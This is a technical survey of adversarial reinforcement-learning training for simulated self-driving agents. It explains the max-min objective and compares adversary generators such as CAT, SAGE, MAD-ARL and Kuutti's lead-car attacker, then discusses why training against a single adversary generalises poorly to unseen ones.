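# Adversarial training of reinforcement-learning driving agents and generalisation to unseen adversaries

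## The driving agent, the adversary and what counts as unseen

In research on self-driving cars, adversarial training means training a driving program in simulation while a second program, the adversary, steers other traffic to make the first one fail. The adversary can create dangerous moments on demand, which is useful because they are rare in recorded driving. Most logs show cars keeping their lanes and stopping at lights, with few sudden cut-ins to learn from. However, the driving program may learn to beat that one adversary and stay weak against others. Nearly all the evidence on how often this happens, and on what helps, comes from simulators, much of it from a few hundred traffic scenes.

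### Reinforcement learning in one episode

The driving program learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, use a typical set-up. A simulated car starts in a road scene from a real recording and drives for a few seconds, making ten decisions a second. At each step the program receives a *state*: the car's own speed, steering and heading, the distance and direction to points on its route, and the readings of a simulated laser scanner whose 30 beams reach 50 metres. It answers with an *action*, which sets the steering, throttle and brake. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, here a neural network, and "driving agent" will mean this policy at the wheel. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by a tenth of a second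 and issues a *reward*:

$$R_t = (d_t - d_{t-1}) + 0.1\,v_t + 10\,[\text{arrived}] - 10\,[\text{crashed}] - 10\,[\text{left the road}]$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance covered along the route by step $t$, $v_t$ is the speed, and each square bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the agent arrives, crashes or leaves the road.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. On a 60-metre route, ignoring the speed bonus, an agent that arrives gets 60 points for distance and 10 for arrival, a total of 70. An agent that crashes after 35 metres gets 35 points and loses 10, a total of 25. Of the 45-point difference, 35 points come from the missed distance and arrival bonus, and only 10 from the crash penalty. An agent that drives slowly and covers only 25 metres without crashing also gets 25. The return alone is therefore a poor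 guide to safety, so researchers count crashes separately.

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, over about a million steps in these experiments. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, which Nie and colleagues set to 0.99. Measured from the start of an episode, a crash at the end, 80 steps or eight seconds later, therefore counts about 0.45 times as much as an immediate one.

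### The adversary and the max-min objective

In ordinary training the other vehicles simply repeat their recorded movements. An adversary replaces the recorded movement of at least one of them. In slightly simplified notation, Nie and colleagues write the resulting contest as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\; J(\theta,\psi), \qquad J(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\dots+\gamma^T R_T\right]$$

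The symbols mean the following.

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the driving agent's network, which training can change and which fix its policy.
- $\psi$ stands for the adversary's own adjustable parameters, and $\Psi$ for the set of adversaries that the designers allow.
- $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, as defined above, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes that this agent drives among this adversary's cars. The adversary affects the rewards only through the traffic: it changes where the other cars go, and so which states the agent meets.
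- $J$ is therefore the expected discounted return of this agent in traffic that this adversary controls.

In the max-min expression, the inner minimum is a given agent's lowest return against any allowed adversary. The outer maximum selects the agent for which this lowest return is highest. Suppose one agent earns a return of 70 against a car that cuts in early and 35 against a car that cuts in late, while another earns 50 and 45. The first has the higher average, but the objective selects the second because its lowest return is 45, compared with 35 for the first.

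In this zero-sum game, the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses. The adversary can lower the agent's return by causing a crash, but also in other ways, such as blocking a junction until the episode runs out. Nie and colleagues show cases of such blocking. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same max-min problem, but its adversary looks only for collisions.

Without limits on the set $\Psi$, the adversary could place a truck too close for the agent to brake in time, and the agent would learn nothing from the crash. Zhang and colleagues require the altered traffic to stay realistic, since otherwise the learned policy would be of no use in practice. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, set numerical limits. Their adversary drives the car ahead of the agent on a motorway, and they keep its speed between 12 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration between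 −6 and 2 metres per second squared, so that the agent could in principle avoid every collision.

If training solved the max-min problem exactly, the agent would already have faced the worst adversary in $\Psi$, and any unfamiliar adversary in the set would leave it with at least as high an expected return. Nobody solves the problem exactly, because one cannot differentiate through a typical physics simulator, and tracing the effect of each choice through a long episode takes a lot of computation. In practice the agent trains against whatever behaviours one particular adversary happens to produce, and the rest of $\Psi$ goes unexplored, which is why generalisation to unseen adversaries becomes a problem.

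The two-player set-up comes from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots while an adversary pushed at chosen points of their bodies, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. They reasoned that a mismatch between simulator and reality acts much like an unexpected force, so a robot that withstands well-aimed pushes should also cope with a heavier body or a slippery floor. The robot and the adversary took turns learning, each while the other's policy stayed fixed. Pinto and colleagues warned that a robot facing a fixed adversary could overfit to it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still builds on the same zero-sum game.

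Some adversaries interfere with the agent itself rather than with the traffic around it. They may corrupt sensor readings, so that the laser scanner reports a gap where there is a van, or control signals, so that the wheels turn a few degrees further than the policy specified. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) deals with control signals and uses a max-min objective of nearly the same form, so the families have to be distinguished by what the adversary controls. Kuutti and colleagues also distinguish between disturbing an agent's observations or actions and controlling a separate vehicle that shares the road with it. Learning to distrust noisy readings does not teach an agent what to do about a car that really is in its lane, so this report covers only adversaries that move other vehicles.

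### Scenes, simulator and measures

Most of the scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues released it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), after searching recordings from several cities for moments when road users react to one another. It contains the tracks of those road users and detailed maps. According to *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on traffic prediction, the dataset has about 103,000 20-second scenarios, from which researchers cut 1.1 million nine-second windows.

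Adversarial training has used very little of this data. Zhang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues each use 500 nine-second scenes, 400 for training and 100 for testing, chosen for their complicated interactions. Zhang and colleagues keep the first second of each scene as recorded, and their adversary rewrites the other eight seconds of one vehicle's motion. The dataset marks this vehicle as relevant to the agent's car. With 100 test scenes, a single crash changes the result of a test run by one percentage point.

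The scenes run in MetaDrive, a free simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) built for this sort of research. It gives up photographic detail for speed, and a single copy can simulate up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary computer. MetaDrive can import recorded maps and traffic. Under *log replay*, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. A replayed car will not brake for an agent that drives more slowly than the human it replaced, so the agent can be hit from behind even with no adversary present. MetaDrive can instead control the other vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts each car's speed to the car in front, so that they react to the agent when it is ahead of them.

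Four measures recur in the results.

- *Route completion* is the share of the planned route that the agent covers.
- *Crash rate* is the share of test episodes in which it collides.
- *Return* is the summed reward, as above.
- *Cost* counts safety violations. Nie and colleagues add 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise.

None of these measures is safe to read alone. Under log replay, an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained against hand-written attacks crashed in 15.6% of test scenes, compared with 19.9% for one trained on plain recordings. But it also completed only 62.4% of its route, compared with 72.9%, and they judge it over-conservative. Both crash rates are high, considering that nobody was attacking either agent. Returns also depend on the reward formula. Zhang and colleagues subtract 1 for hitting a vehicle, while Nie and colleagues subtract 10, so a return of 45 describes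 different driving in each paper.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers who report that an agent copes with unseen conditions may have run any of four quite different tests. A hypothetical cut-in illustrates the differences. The agent is driving in the middle lane of three, and a car in the left lane is slightly ahead of it. In the recording, that car stays in its lane. During training, the adversary repeatedly makes it swerve across the agent's path, until the agent learns to slow down and move right as soon as the car starts to drift. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a similar case, in which the trained agent changes lane ahead of time and yields to a car that cuts in.

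The mildest test keeps the same adversary but changes the scene, for example with a different bend in the road, thicker traffic or a car that swerves in from the other side. On their 100 held-out scenes, Zhang and colleagues' agent crashed in 28.2% of episodes against the adversary that had trained it, compared with 43.3% for an agent trained on plain recordings. This is good evidence that the agent did more than memorise the 400 stretches of road it trained on, but weak evidence about other attacks, because the same procedure generated the attacks in training and testing. If that procedure favours quick swerves, the agent may never have encountered a car that moves in gently and then brakes hard.

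A tougher test uses an adversary built by another method. Each adversary has its own *adversary distribution*, the probabilities with which it produces different behaviours in a given scene. For example, one may usually swerve while another usually blocks. In the imaginary scene, a car might now come up on the right and occupy the lane the agent has learned to escape into, so the agent would steer into it. Nie and colleagues run this kind of test by placing every agent in five environments, one with log replay and four with different adversaries. Some agents have trained against adversaries that are new to others, so whether an adversary counts as unseen depends on the agent.

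Even so, nobody designed these adversaries around the weaknesses of the agent under test. They do adapt to it a little. In Nie and colleagues' procedure for generating attacks, the agent first drives the scene under log replay, and the adversary then aims a trajectory at the path the agent took. The adversary does not learn from repeated failures against that agent.

Training a new adversary against the finished agent removes this protection. The experimenter freezes the agent and trains the adversary against it for thousands of episodes. The adversary may learn that the agent moves right whenever the car on its left drifts by half a metre, and use a well-timed drift to send it into a parked lorry. An adversary made for general use would have little reason to do this, since half a metre of drift is harmless to most drivers. Kuutti and colleagues ran such a test in their motorway simulation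 and found that training against one fixed adversary had made their policy easier to exploit. The trained policy collided 2,490 times while new adversaries trained against it for 2,500 episodes each, compared with 800 times for the same policy before any adversarial training. The policy began as an imitation of the simulator's built-in driver and never had a reward of its own, so it is similar to the agents described above but not quite the same.

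Rare events in recorded traffic are a different matter again, because no adversary is involved. Nie and colleagues searched 500 further Waymo segments, none of which their agents had trained on, for four kinds of trouble:

- a time to collision under 0.4 seconds, that is, the time left before two road users would touch if they carried on as they were;
- a gap of less than one second between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it;
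- deceleration harder than 4 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 4 metres per second cubed;
- movements of an unusual shape, from the two sparsest of ten groups into which an algorithm had sorted them.

In the cut-in scene, the car on the left might swerve to avoid something on the road while a van sits in the agent's blind spot on the right. Neither driver is aiming at the agent, but both vehicles matter at once, and an agent that has only faced a single attacker may not respond well. Getting through every recorded emergency is also weak evidence that an agent can handle a determined attacker, because the drivers in those recordings were trying to avoid a crash. Nie and colleagues run these tests only in simulation, rebuilding each event in MetaDrive, where the surrounding cars either repeat the recording or follow simple driving rules.

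## How learned adversaries are built

The controls and reward that designers give an adversary largely determine what it can do, and therefore what a driving agent can learn from it. For example, an adversary that controls only the speed of the car in front cannot cut in, so an agent trained only against that adversary gets no practice with cut-ins.

### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

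One way to build an adversary is to train it as one trains the driving agent, but to reward it when the agent gets into trouble. In 2020, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, put such an adversary in the leading car on a straight motorway, with a neural network driving the car behind. Every 40 milliseconds the adversary receives four numbers: the speed and acceleration of the following car, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the *time headway*, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. It outputs a single number, its own acceleration for the next step. Its reward at each step is

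$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{h},\,100\right)$$

where $h$ is the headway in seconds. The following car tries to keep $h$ at 2 seconds, which gives the adversary 0.5 per step. At a headway of 0.2 seconds it gets 5, and the cap of 100 stops the reward from growing without limit as the cars touch. Because the reward rises steadily as the gap closes, the adversary gets useful feedback long before it causes its first crash.

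Kuutti and colleagues limited the adversary's speed and acceleration because they wanted crashes that would be the following car's fault. They point to an earlier adversary, built by Behzadan and Munir without such limits, which came up behind its target at high speed. Almost no driver could have avoided that crash, so it reveals little about the target's weaknesses.

The adversary was tested on two published car-following networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Each had already driven for ten hours behind hand-scripted lead cars without a crash. The imitation network had looked safer in those drives because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the other. Across 100,000 episodes, adversaries made the imitation network crash 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning network 16 times. The crashes also revealed that the imitation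 network keeps accelerating whenever its headway exceeds two seconds, even if the car in front is braking.

Each training run tended to settle on one kind of attack. In one run, the adversary kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower was approaching under hard acceleration, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it brought both cars down to a low speed, accelerated away, waited for the follower to chase it, and braked. Kuutti and colleagues found this variety helpful for testing, since one can train several adversaries. An agent trained against a single adversary, however, may face only a small part of what the adversary's controls allow. This adversary also could not change lanes or attack from behind. They used it only for testing and retrained neither network, but added retraining the following year in *ARC*.

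Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, also retrained their driving agents after training an adversary. Their system, MAD-ARL, uses a T-junction in CARLA, a simulator that renders street scenes for cameras. Two driving agents must go straight across, and the adversary must turn left. Each car receives only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own front camera and picks one of nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. They first trained the two agents for 610 episodes with no adversary present. They then froze the agents' weights and trained the adversary against one of them for 101 episodes. Finally, they unfroze the agents and retrained them for 306 episodes with the adversary at the junction.

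The experiment used two adversaries. Both earned rewards for distance and speed, plus 0.05 for steering off the road or out of lane, and one also earned 5 for a collision. Oddly, the adversary without the collision bonus raised the first agent's score for hitting other cars more. On a scale from 0 to 1, that score was 0 with no adversary, 0.19 with the adversary that had the bonus, and 0.55 with the one that didn't. Retraining against the adversary without the bonus lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.08. Retraining against the one with the bonus raised the score from 0.19 to 0.26 for the first agent and from 0.10 to 0.39 for the second.

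Sharif and Marijan think the agents could rarely recover from deliberate crashes and so had little chance to learn how to avoid them. That is plausible, but a few hundred episodes at one junction are weak evidence. They tested the retrained agents among the adversaries used for retraining, and report no test of agents retrained on one adversary against the other. The adversary always starts from the same spot at the same junction, so it cannot produce a motorway cut-in or a rear-end trap. Only the simulator's physics limits how strangely it can drive.

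Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow a similar sequence on a simulated motorway. They use two standard learning algorithms, PPO for the driving agent and TD3 for the adversary, so the pipeline runs PPO, TD3, PPO:

1. A driving agent learns among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and a fixed rule for changing lanes.
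2. An adversary learns to make that agent fail.
3. A new driving agent learns on a road where the surrounding cars are copies of the adversary.

Every learned car receives the positions and speeds of five nearby vehicles and chooses among five commands: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The adversary gets 1 point if only the agent crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. Driving into the agent crashes both cars, so the adversary earns the full point only by making the agent hit something else, such as a third car. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the adversary must also protect its own car.

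This design allows indirect attacks that the 2020 motorway adversary could not make. But a built-in controller turns each command into steering and throttle, so the adversary cannot control how sharply it swerves. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the new agent in 100 runs on a three-lane road among the same adversaries it had trained against. It lasted longer and earned more reward than the agent from the first step. They do not report a crash rate for these runs or a test against any other adversary.

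In both pipelines, the adversary stops learning before the agent's retraining begins. If the agent then learns to counter it, the adversary cannot adapt without another round of reinforcement learning.

### CAT: choosing among plausible futures

Zhang and colleagues avoid that extra round in *CAT* by using an existing traffic-prediction model instead of training an adversary. The model generates several possible paths for a car, and *CAT* picks one on which the car would hit the agent. The inputs are the road map, the first second of recorded movement, and the paths the agent has recently driven in the same scene. The output is a complete eight-second path for one vehicle, which the simulator plays back while the agent drives.

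The rule for picking the path comes from a short derivation. The symbols are as follows.

- $X$ is what is known after the first second: the map and everyone's movements so far.
- $V$ is a possible future path of the attacking vehicle.
- $A$ is a possible future path of the agent.
- $C$ is the event that the two collide.

The derivation starts from the max-min problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent always heads for its destination and that a crash ends the episode. Under these assumptions only a crash can lower the return, so the worst traffic is traffic that leads to a crash. This step also removes blocking from the adversary's repertoire, because a car that merely stands in the way scores nothing. The adversary now looks for the path that is most probable given that a collision happens, adding up over everything the agent might do:

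$$\max_V \sum_A P(A,V \mid C,X)$$

Nobody can measure this probability directly, since recorded traffic contains few crashes. Bayes' rule turns it into quantities that one can estimate:

$$P(A,V \mid C,X) = \frac{P(C \mid A,V,X)\;P(A,V \mid X)}{P(C \mid X)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate path, so it cannot change which one wins and can be dropped. Once both paths are known, whether they collide is a matter of geometry, and $X$ drops out of $P(C \mid A,V,X)$. The remaining joint probability splits into the probability of the attacker's path and the probability of the agent's response to it:

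$$P(A,V \mid X) = P(V \mid X)\;P(A \mid V,X)$$

Putting the pieces together gives each candidate path a score:

$$\text{score}(V) = P(V \mid X)\,\sum_A P(A \mid V,X)\;P(C \mid A,V)$$

The split into two probabilities holds for any pair of paths. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agent reacts to the attacker but not vice versa. This assumption fits *CAT*, which fixes the attacker's path before the episode begins.

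*CAT* estimates each part of the score separately. For $P(V \mid X)$, it uses DenseTNT, a motion predictor pre-trained on ordinary driving, to propose 32 candidate paths and give each a probability. These probabilities serve as the traffic prior and are lower for paths that few drivers would take. For the agent's response, *CAT* stores the last five paths that the agent drove in the scene and weights each by how likely the agent's policy was to produce it. For the collision term, it checks whether the cars' outlines overlap at any step along the two paths. The term equals $0.99^k$ if they first overlap at step $k$, and 0 if they never overlap. Later collisions count for less because forecasts become less reliable further ahead.

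In an invented example of how the parts combine, the agent is in the middle lane and another car is slightly ahead on its left. The traffic model proposes three futures for that car. The agent has two stored paths, one in which it holds its speed (weight 0.6) and one in which it brakes early (weight 0.4).

| Other car's path | Probability | Hits the agent holding its speed | Hits the agent braking early | Score |
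|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | Never | Never | 0 |
| Merges gently | 0.25 | At step 40 | Never | 0.100 |
| Swerves sharply | 0.05 | At step 15 | At step 20 | 0.042 |

The gentle merge scores $0.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.99^{40} = 0.100$. The swerve scores $0.05 \times (0.6 \times 0.99^{15} + 0.4 \times 0.99^{20}) = 0.042$. *CAT* picks the merge because it is five times as probable in ordinary traffic, even though the swerve would hit the agent on both of its paths.

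Now suppose training teaches the agent to brake early, so the weights shift to 0.1 for holding its speed and 0.9 for braking. The merge's score drops to 0.017 while the swerve's stays at 0.041, so *CAT* switches to the swerve. The training is *closed-loop* because the attack changes as the agent changes, with no further training of the adversary.

The estimate of the agent's response is the weakest of the three. In the formula, $P(A \mid V,X)$ should describe how the agent would react to each candidate path. *CAT* uses the same stored agent paths for all 32 candidates, so it cannot account for an agent that would brake for a swerve but not for a merge. The stored paths may also be old. Training picks scenes at random from a set of 400, so the agent sees a given scene about once every 400 episodes, and the oldest of its five stored paths there is on average about 2,000 episodes old.

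Even so, the attacks often work. In 100 test scenes, they hit a car replaying its recorded path 91% of the time and a trained reinforcement-learning agent 69% of the time. With only one stored path, success against the trained agent fell to 62%. *CAT* needs about three seconds per scene with five stored paths and under one second with one. STRIVE, an earlier generator that searches for each attack by gradient descent, takes two to three minutes, which is too slow to generate new attacks during training that runs for thousands of episodes.

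*CAT* can only choose from paths that the traffic model proposes. It uses one attacker at a time, so two cars cannot box the agent in. Pedestrians and cyclists never attack. The attacker cannot adjust its path after the episode starts, even if the agent dodges. Because *CAT* always picks the highest-scoring path, it repeats the same attack whenever the candidates and stored paths stay the same, even if the runner-up scores almost as high.

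### SAGE: an adversary with adjustable aggressiveness

Zhang and colleagues describe *CAT*'s attacks as consistent with human driving. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, disagree, and mention vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to reach the agent. The *CAT* score allows for this in principle. If all the likely paths miss the agent, *CAT* will select an odd path that hits, however small its probability, because paths that miss score zero.

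Nie and colleagues' own generator, SAGE, starts from the same DenseTNT model, with the same inputs and the same kind of output, a complete path for one vehicle. They retrain the model to propose dangerous but believable paths, instead of searching its proposals for a collision. The retraining uses *preference training*, a technique developed for language models, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs where one is marked as better.

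For each scene, the model proposes 32 paths. A program checks each path against the map and fails any that crosses the edge of the road or hits another background vehicle. Every path that passes ranks above every path that fails. Among those that pass, the ranking depends on danger and realism.

The danger score is $10\,(1 - t/T)$ if the path hits the agent at step $t$ out of $T$, so earlier collisions score higher. If the path misses, the score is $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the two cars. A collision two seconds into the eight-second path therefore scores 7.5, and a miss by five metres scores about 0.37. The realism penalty grows when a car accelerates or brakes at more than about 7 metres per second squared, corners too hard, or turns quickly while barely moving, as it would if it were spinning on the spot.

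Nie and colleagues then train two copies of the model with opposite priorities. The aggressive copy ranks paths by 0.9 times danger minus 0.1 times the penalty, and the realistic copy swaps the two weights. If the collision with a danger score of 7.5 has a penalty of 4, and the five-metre miss has a penalty of 2, the aggressive copy scores them 6.35 and 0.13 and learns to prefer the collision. The realistic copy scores them −2.85 and −1.76 and learns to prefer the miss. They leave out pairs of acceptable paths whose scores differ by 0.2 or less, since such a small difference may mean nothing.

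For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]\right)$$

where

- $w$ is the preferred path and $l$ the other one;
- $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a path, and $\pi_0$ the probability that the original traffic model gives to it;
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
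- $\beta$, here 0.05, sets how strongly the preferences act relative to the pull of the original model.

At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the preferred path's probability, relative to its value under the original model, rises more than the other path's. Comparing every change with the original model discourages the new model from losing what the original learned about ordinary traffic.

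With the two copies finished, a user can set the aggressiveness without any more training. SAGE averages the networks weight by weight:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{real}}$ and $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ are the weights of the realistic and aggressive copies, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. The mixed network proposes a set of paths, and SAGE picks the best according to the chosen balance of danger and realism.

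Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually does not produce a working network. The two networks here, however, started from the same model and stayed close to it, and Nie and colleagues found that networks on the straight line between them scored at least as well as a simple average of the two endpoints' scores. Averaging the paths works less well, because if one copy passes a parked car on the left and the other on the right, the average path goes through the car. In their comparison, mixing weights gave more realistic attacks than mixing paths at each level of danger.

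Against a car that repeats its recorded path, SAGE's collision rate rose from 16% of scenes at the mildest setting to 50% in the middle and 76% at the most aggressive. Nie and colleagues measured 95% for *CAT* in the same test. Against a trained driving agent, the two were nearly equal, at 28% for SAGE and 30% for *CAT*. Zhang and colleagues report a much higher 62% for *CAT* with one stored path, but the agents differed, and Nie and colleagues used a filtered set of 370 scenes.

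SAGE also had much lower realism penalties than *CAT*. When the car under attack followed its recorded path, SAGE's penalty for unnatural turning was 1.4, compared with 8.9 for *CAT*. The comparison somewhat favours SAGE, because it trained on this penalty and *CAT* did not. The result supports the complaint about spinning cars but does not show that human drivers would find SAGE's attacks believable.

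#### The training schedule

SAGE makes attacks more aggressive and more frequent as it trains a driving agent. $\lambda$ rises steadily during training, and the weight on danger in the final choice of path goes from 0.5 to 1. The share of episodes that contain an adversary rises from one in ten at the start to nine in ten by the halfway point. If that increase is linear, about half of the episodes contain an attack a quarter of the way through training, and the rest are plain log replay.

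Nie and colleagues introduced the schedule because frequent violent attacks can disrupt an agent that has barely learned to steer. They also wanted to stop the agent from forgetting how to drive in normal traffic. As a side effect, the agent meets mild attacks earlier in training and severe ones later. In the last part of training, most episodes use an adversary near its most aggressive setting, and the schedule does not return to milder attacks.

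Like *CAT*, SAGE aims each new attack at the agent's most recent path. SAGE's two network copies stay fixed while the agent trains, whereas the generator in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* keeps learning alongside the agent. SAGE uses a single attacker, whose path is fixed in advance. Its map check also excludes some real driver behaviour, such as mounting the kerb or hitting a third car before reaching the agent.

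### The hand-written adversary

Most comparisons include an adversary that involves no learning, under a name such as "rule-based" or "heuristic". The version by Zhang and colleagues uses the same attacking vehicle as *CAT* and draws a smooth Bézier curve through a mix of points from the agent's planned route and the vehicle's own recorded path. The vehicle then follows this curve across the agent's route. The objective is to leave the agent less room to drive, and a collision is only one possible result.

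Nie and colleagues use the same recipe as a baseline. It hit the car on its recorded path in every scene and their trained agent in 66%, more than twice as often as *CAT* or SAGE. But the recipe includes no check that a car could follow the curve. Against the trained agent, its penalty for implausible acceleration and turning was about 114, compared with 2 to 3 for *CAT* and SAGE. Many of its attacks may therefore be impossible for a real car, so its high success rate does not make it the best adversary to train against.

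It also has the smallest range of behaviour of the adversaries that work on recorded traffic. It can cut in and block, but it cannot brake suddenly in front of the agent unless the recorded car did something similar. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's planned route stays the same throughout training, so an agent that learns to dodge the curve faces much the same curve next time.

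### The designs side by side

| Adversary | Objective | Realism constraint | Does it follow the agent during training? | Range of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car of Kuutti and colleagues | Shorten the headway until the follower crashes | Limits on speed and acceleration | Not applicable: the networks under test are never retrained | Braking and accelerating in one lane; usually one tactic per training run |
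| MAD-ARL, by Sharif and Marijan | Drive off the road, with or without a bonus for collisions | Simulator physics only | No, it stops learning before the agents retrain | Free steering and speed, but at one junction from one starting point |
| Pipeline of Srinivasan and colleagues | Make the agent crash, preferably without crashing too | A built-in controller handles steering; a penalty for crashing alone | No, it stops learning before the new agent trains | Lane changes and speed changes on a motorway, including indirect attacks |
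| *CAT*, by Zhang and colleagues | Find the most probable path that ends in a collision | Probability under a traffic model | Yes, through the agent's last five paths in the scene | One of 32 proposed paths for a single vehicle, fixed before the episode |
| SAGE, by Nie and colleagues | Balance danger against realism at an adjustable setting | Map check, realism penalty and closeness to a traffic model | Yes, through the agent's most recent path; aggressiveness follows a schedule | Mild to severe paths for a single vehicle, fixed before the episode |
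| Hand-written adversary | Occupy points on the agent's route | A smooth curve, with no check on speed or grip | No, it aims at the planned route | Cut-ins and blocking by a single vehicle |

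## Why training against one adversary gives a narrow defence

A small game with made-up crash rates shows how an agent can do well in training and badly afterwards. The adversary can either cut in front of the agent or tailgate it, and the agent can either brake or swerve into the next lane.

| Agent's response | Crash rate against a cut-in | Crash rate against a tailgater | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
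| Brake | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Swerve | 35% | 10% | 35% |
| Brake with probability 5/12, otherwise swerve | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

An agent that trains only on cut-ins learns to brake, because 5% is better than 35%. Its training results look excellent, even though braking has the highest worst case in the table.

Retraining the adversary does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the driving agent and the adversary take turns switching to their *best response*, the policy that does best against the opponent's current policy.

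1. The agent brakes for cut-ins and crashes 5% of the time.
2. The adversary switches to tailgating, and the crash rate rises to 40%.
3. The agent switches to swerving, and the rate falls to 10%.
4. The adversary goes back to cutting in, and the rate rises to 35%.

The agent then returns to braking and the cycle starts again. If the experimenter records crashes only after the agent's turns, the recorded crash rate alternates between 5% and 10%, which looks like success, although the agent's worst-case crash rate never drops below 35%. This procedure, in which the learner trains only against its opponent's newest policy, is called iterated best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats it as a special case of a broader method.

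Choosing between the two actions at random gives a lower worst-case crash rate than always taking either one. If the agent brakes with probability $p$, its crash rate in percent is $5p + 35(1-p) = 35 - 30p$ against cut-ins and $40p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 30p$ against tailgaters. Both rates are 22.5% at $p = 5/12$. Any other value of $p$ raises one of them, so no mixture has a lower worst case.

In the game, the agent must choose before it can tell the attacks apart. A real driver can often see which attack is coming, and could then brake for cut-ins and swerve for tailgaters, with a worst case of 10%. But an agent that has never met a tailgater has had no chance to learn to swerve for one. Real training is also less exact than the game. According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), deep reinforcement learning may never reach a best response, because it gets stuck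 at a poor solution or the network cannot represent the best policy.

At least five problems can narrow an agent's defence in practice, and they need different remedies.

### The agent visits few states

Reinforcement learning updates the agent's network using the states the agent encounters in training episodes, and the adversary influences which states those are. If every training attack is a cut-in from the left at about the same distance, the agent gets plenty of feedback on that situation but none on a car closing from behind. In unfamiliar states, it steers and brakes using weights fitted to other situations.

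A successful defence can further narrow the range of situations an agent practises. An agent that learns to keep a long gap will rarely be in a short one again, so it gets little further practice at escaping from one. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar limit in zero-sum games, where a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents cannot generalise to parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches.

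One can test whether lack of practice is the cause by recording the states the agent visits in training and checking where its crashes against a new adversary begin. If most begin in states that were rare in training, lack of practice is a likely explanation. If they begin in familiar states, the cause is something else.

Two existing tools could help with such a test. *VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) records one driving agent's actions against different attackers and plots them in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar actions close together. A wider spread suggests that an attacker has provoked more kinds of behaviour. The spread is only a rough guide, because t-SNE is better at keeping similar actions together than at preserving the distances between them.

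Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, track how the agent's policy changes during training by checking what it would do in 149 fixed states, some typical and some close to a collision. The same check could show whether training against one adversary has improved the agent's responses only in the situations that this adversary creates.

### The adversary settles on one attack

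An adversary rewarded for making the agent fail has no incentive to vary its behaviour once it has found an attack that works, because trying something else may reduce its reward.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a lane-changing agent against an adversary that disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of the maximum. In the zero-sum version of the game, the adversary's best choice was almost always the largest disturbance. The adversary therefore became predictable, and the agent overfitted to it and coped poorly with other patterns of disturbance. The road had no other vehicles, so the experiment supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often traffic adversaries behave this way.

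Cai and colleagues used a traffic adversary, a single car that meets the agent at a junction. They rewarded it only for causing a collision, which rarely happens early in its training. At a crossing without traffic lights, several standard learning algorithms struggled to produce effective attacks and tended to settle on one pattern of attack.

To counter this, Cai and colleagues added a reward for novelty. One small network learns to predict the output of another whose random weights stay fixed. The prediction error is large in states on which the first network has had little training, and the adversary earns a bonus proportional to the squared error. The adversary's crash rate fell early in training and then climbed to a high level, as expected if it explored first and exploited later.

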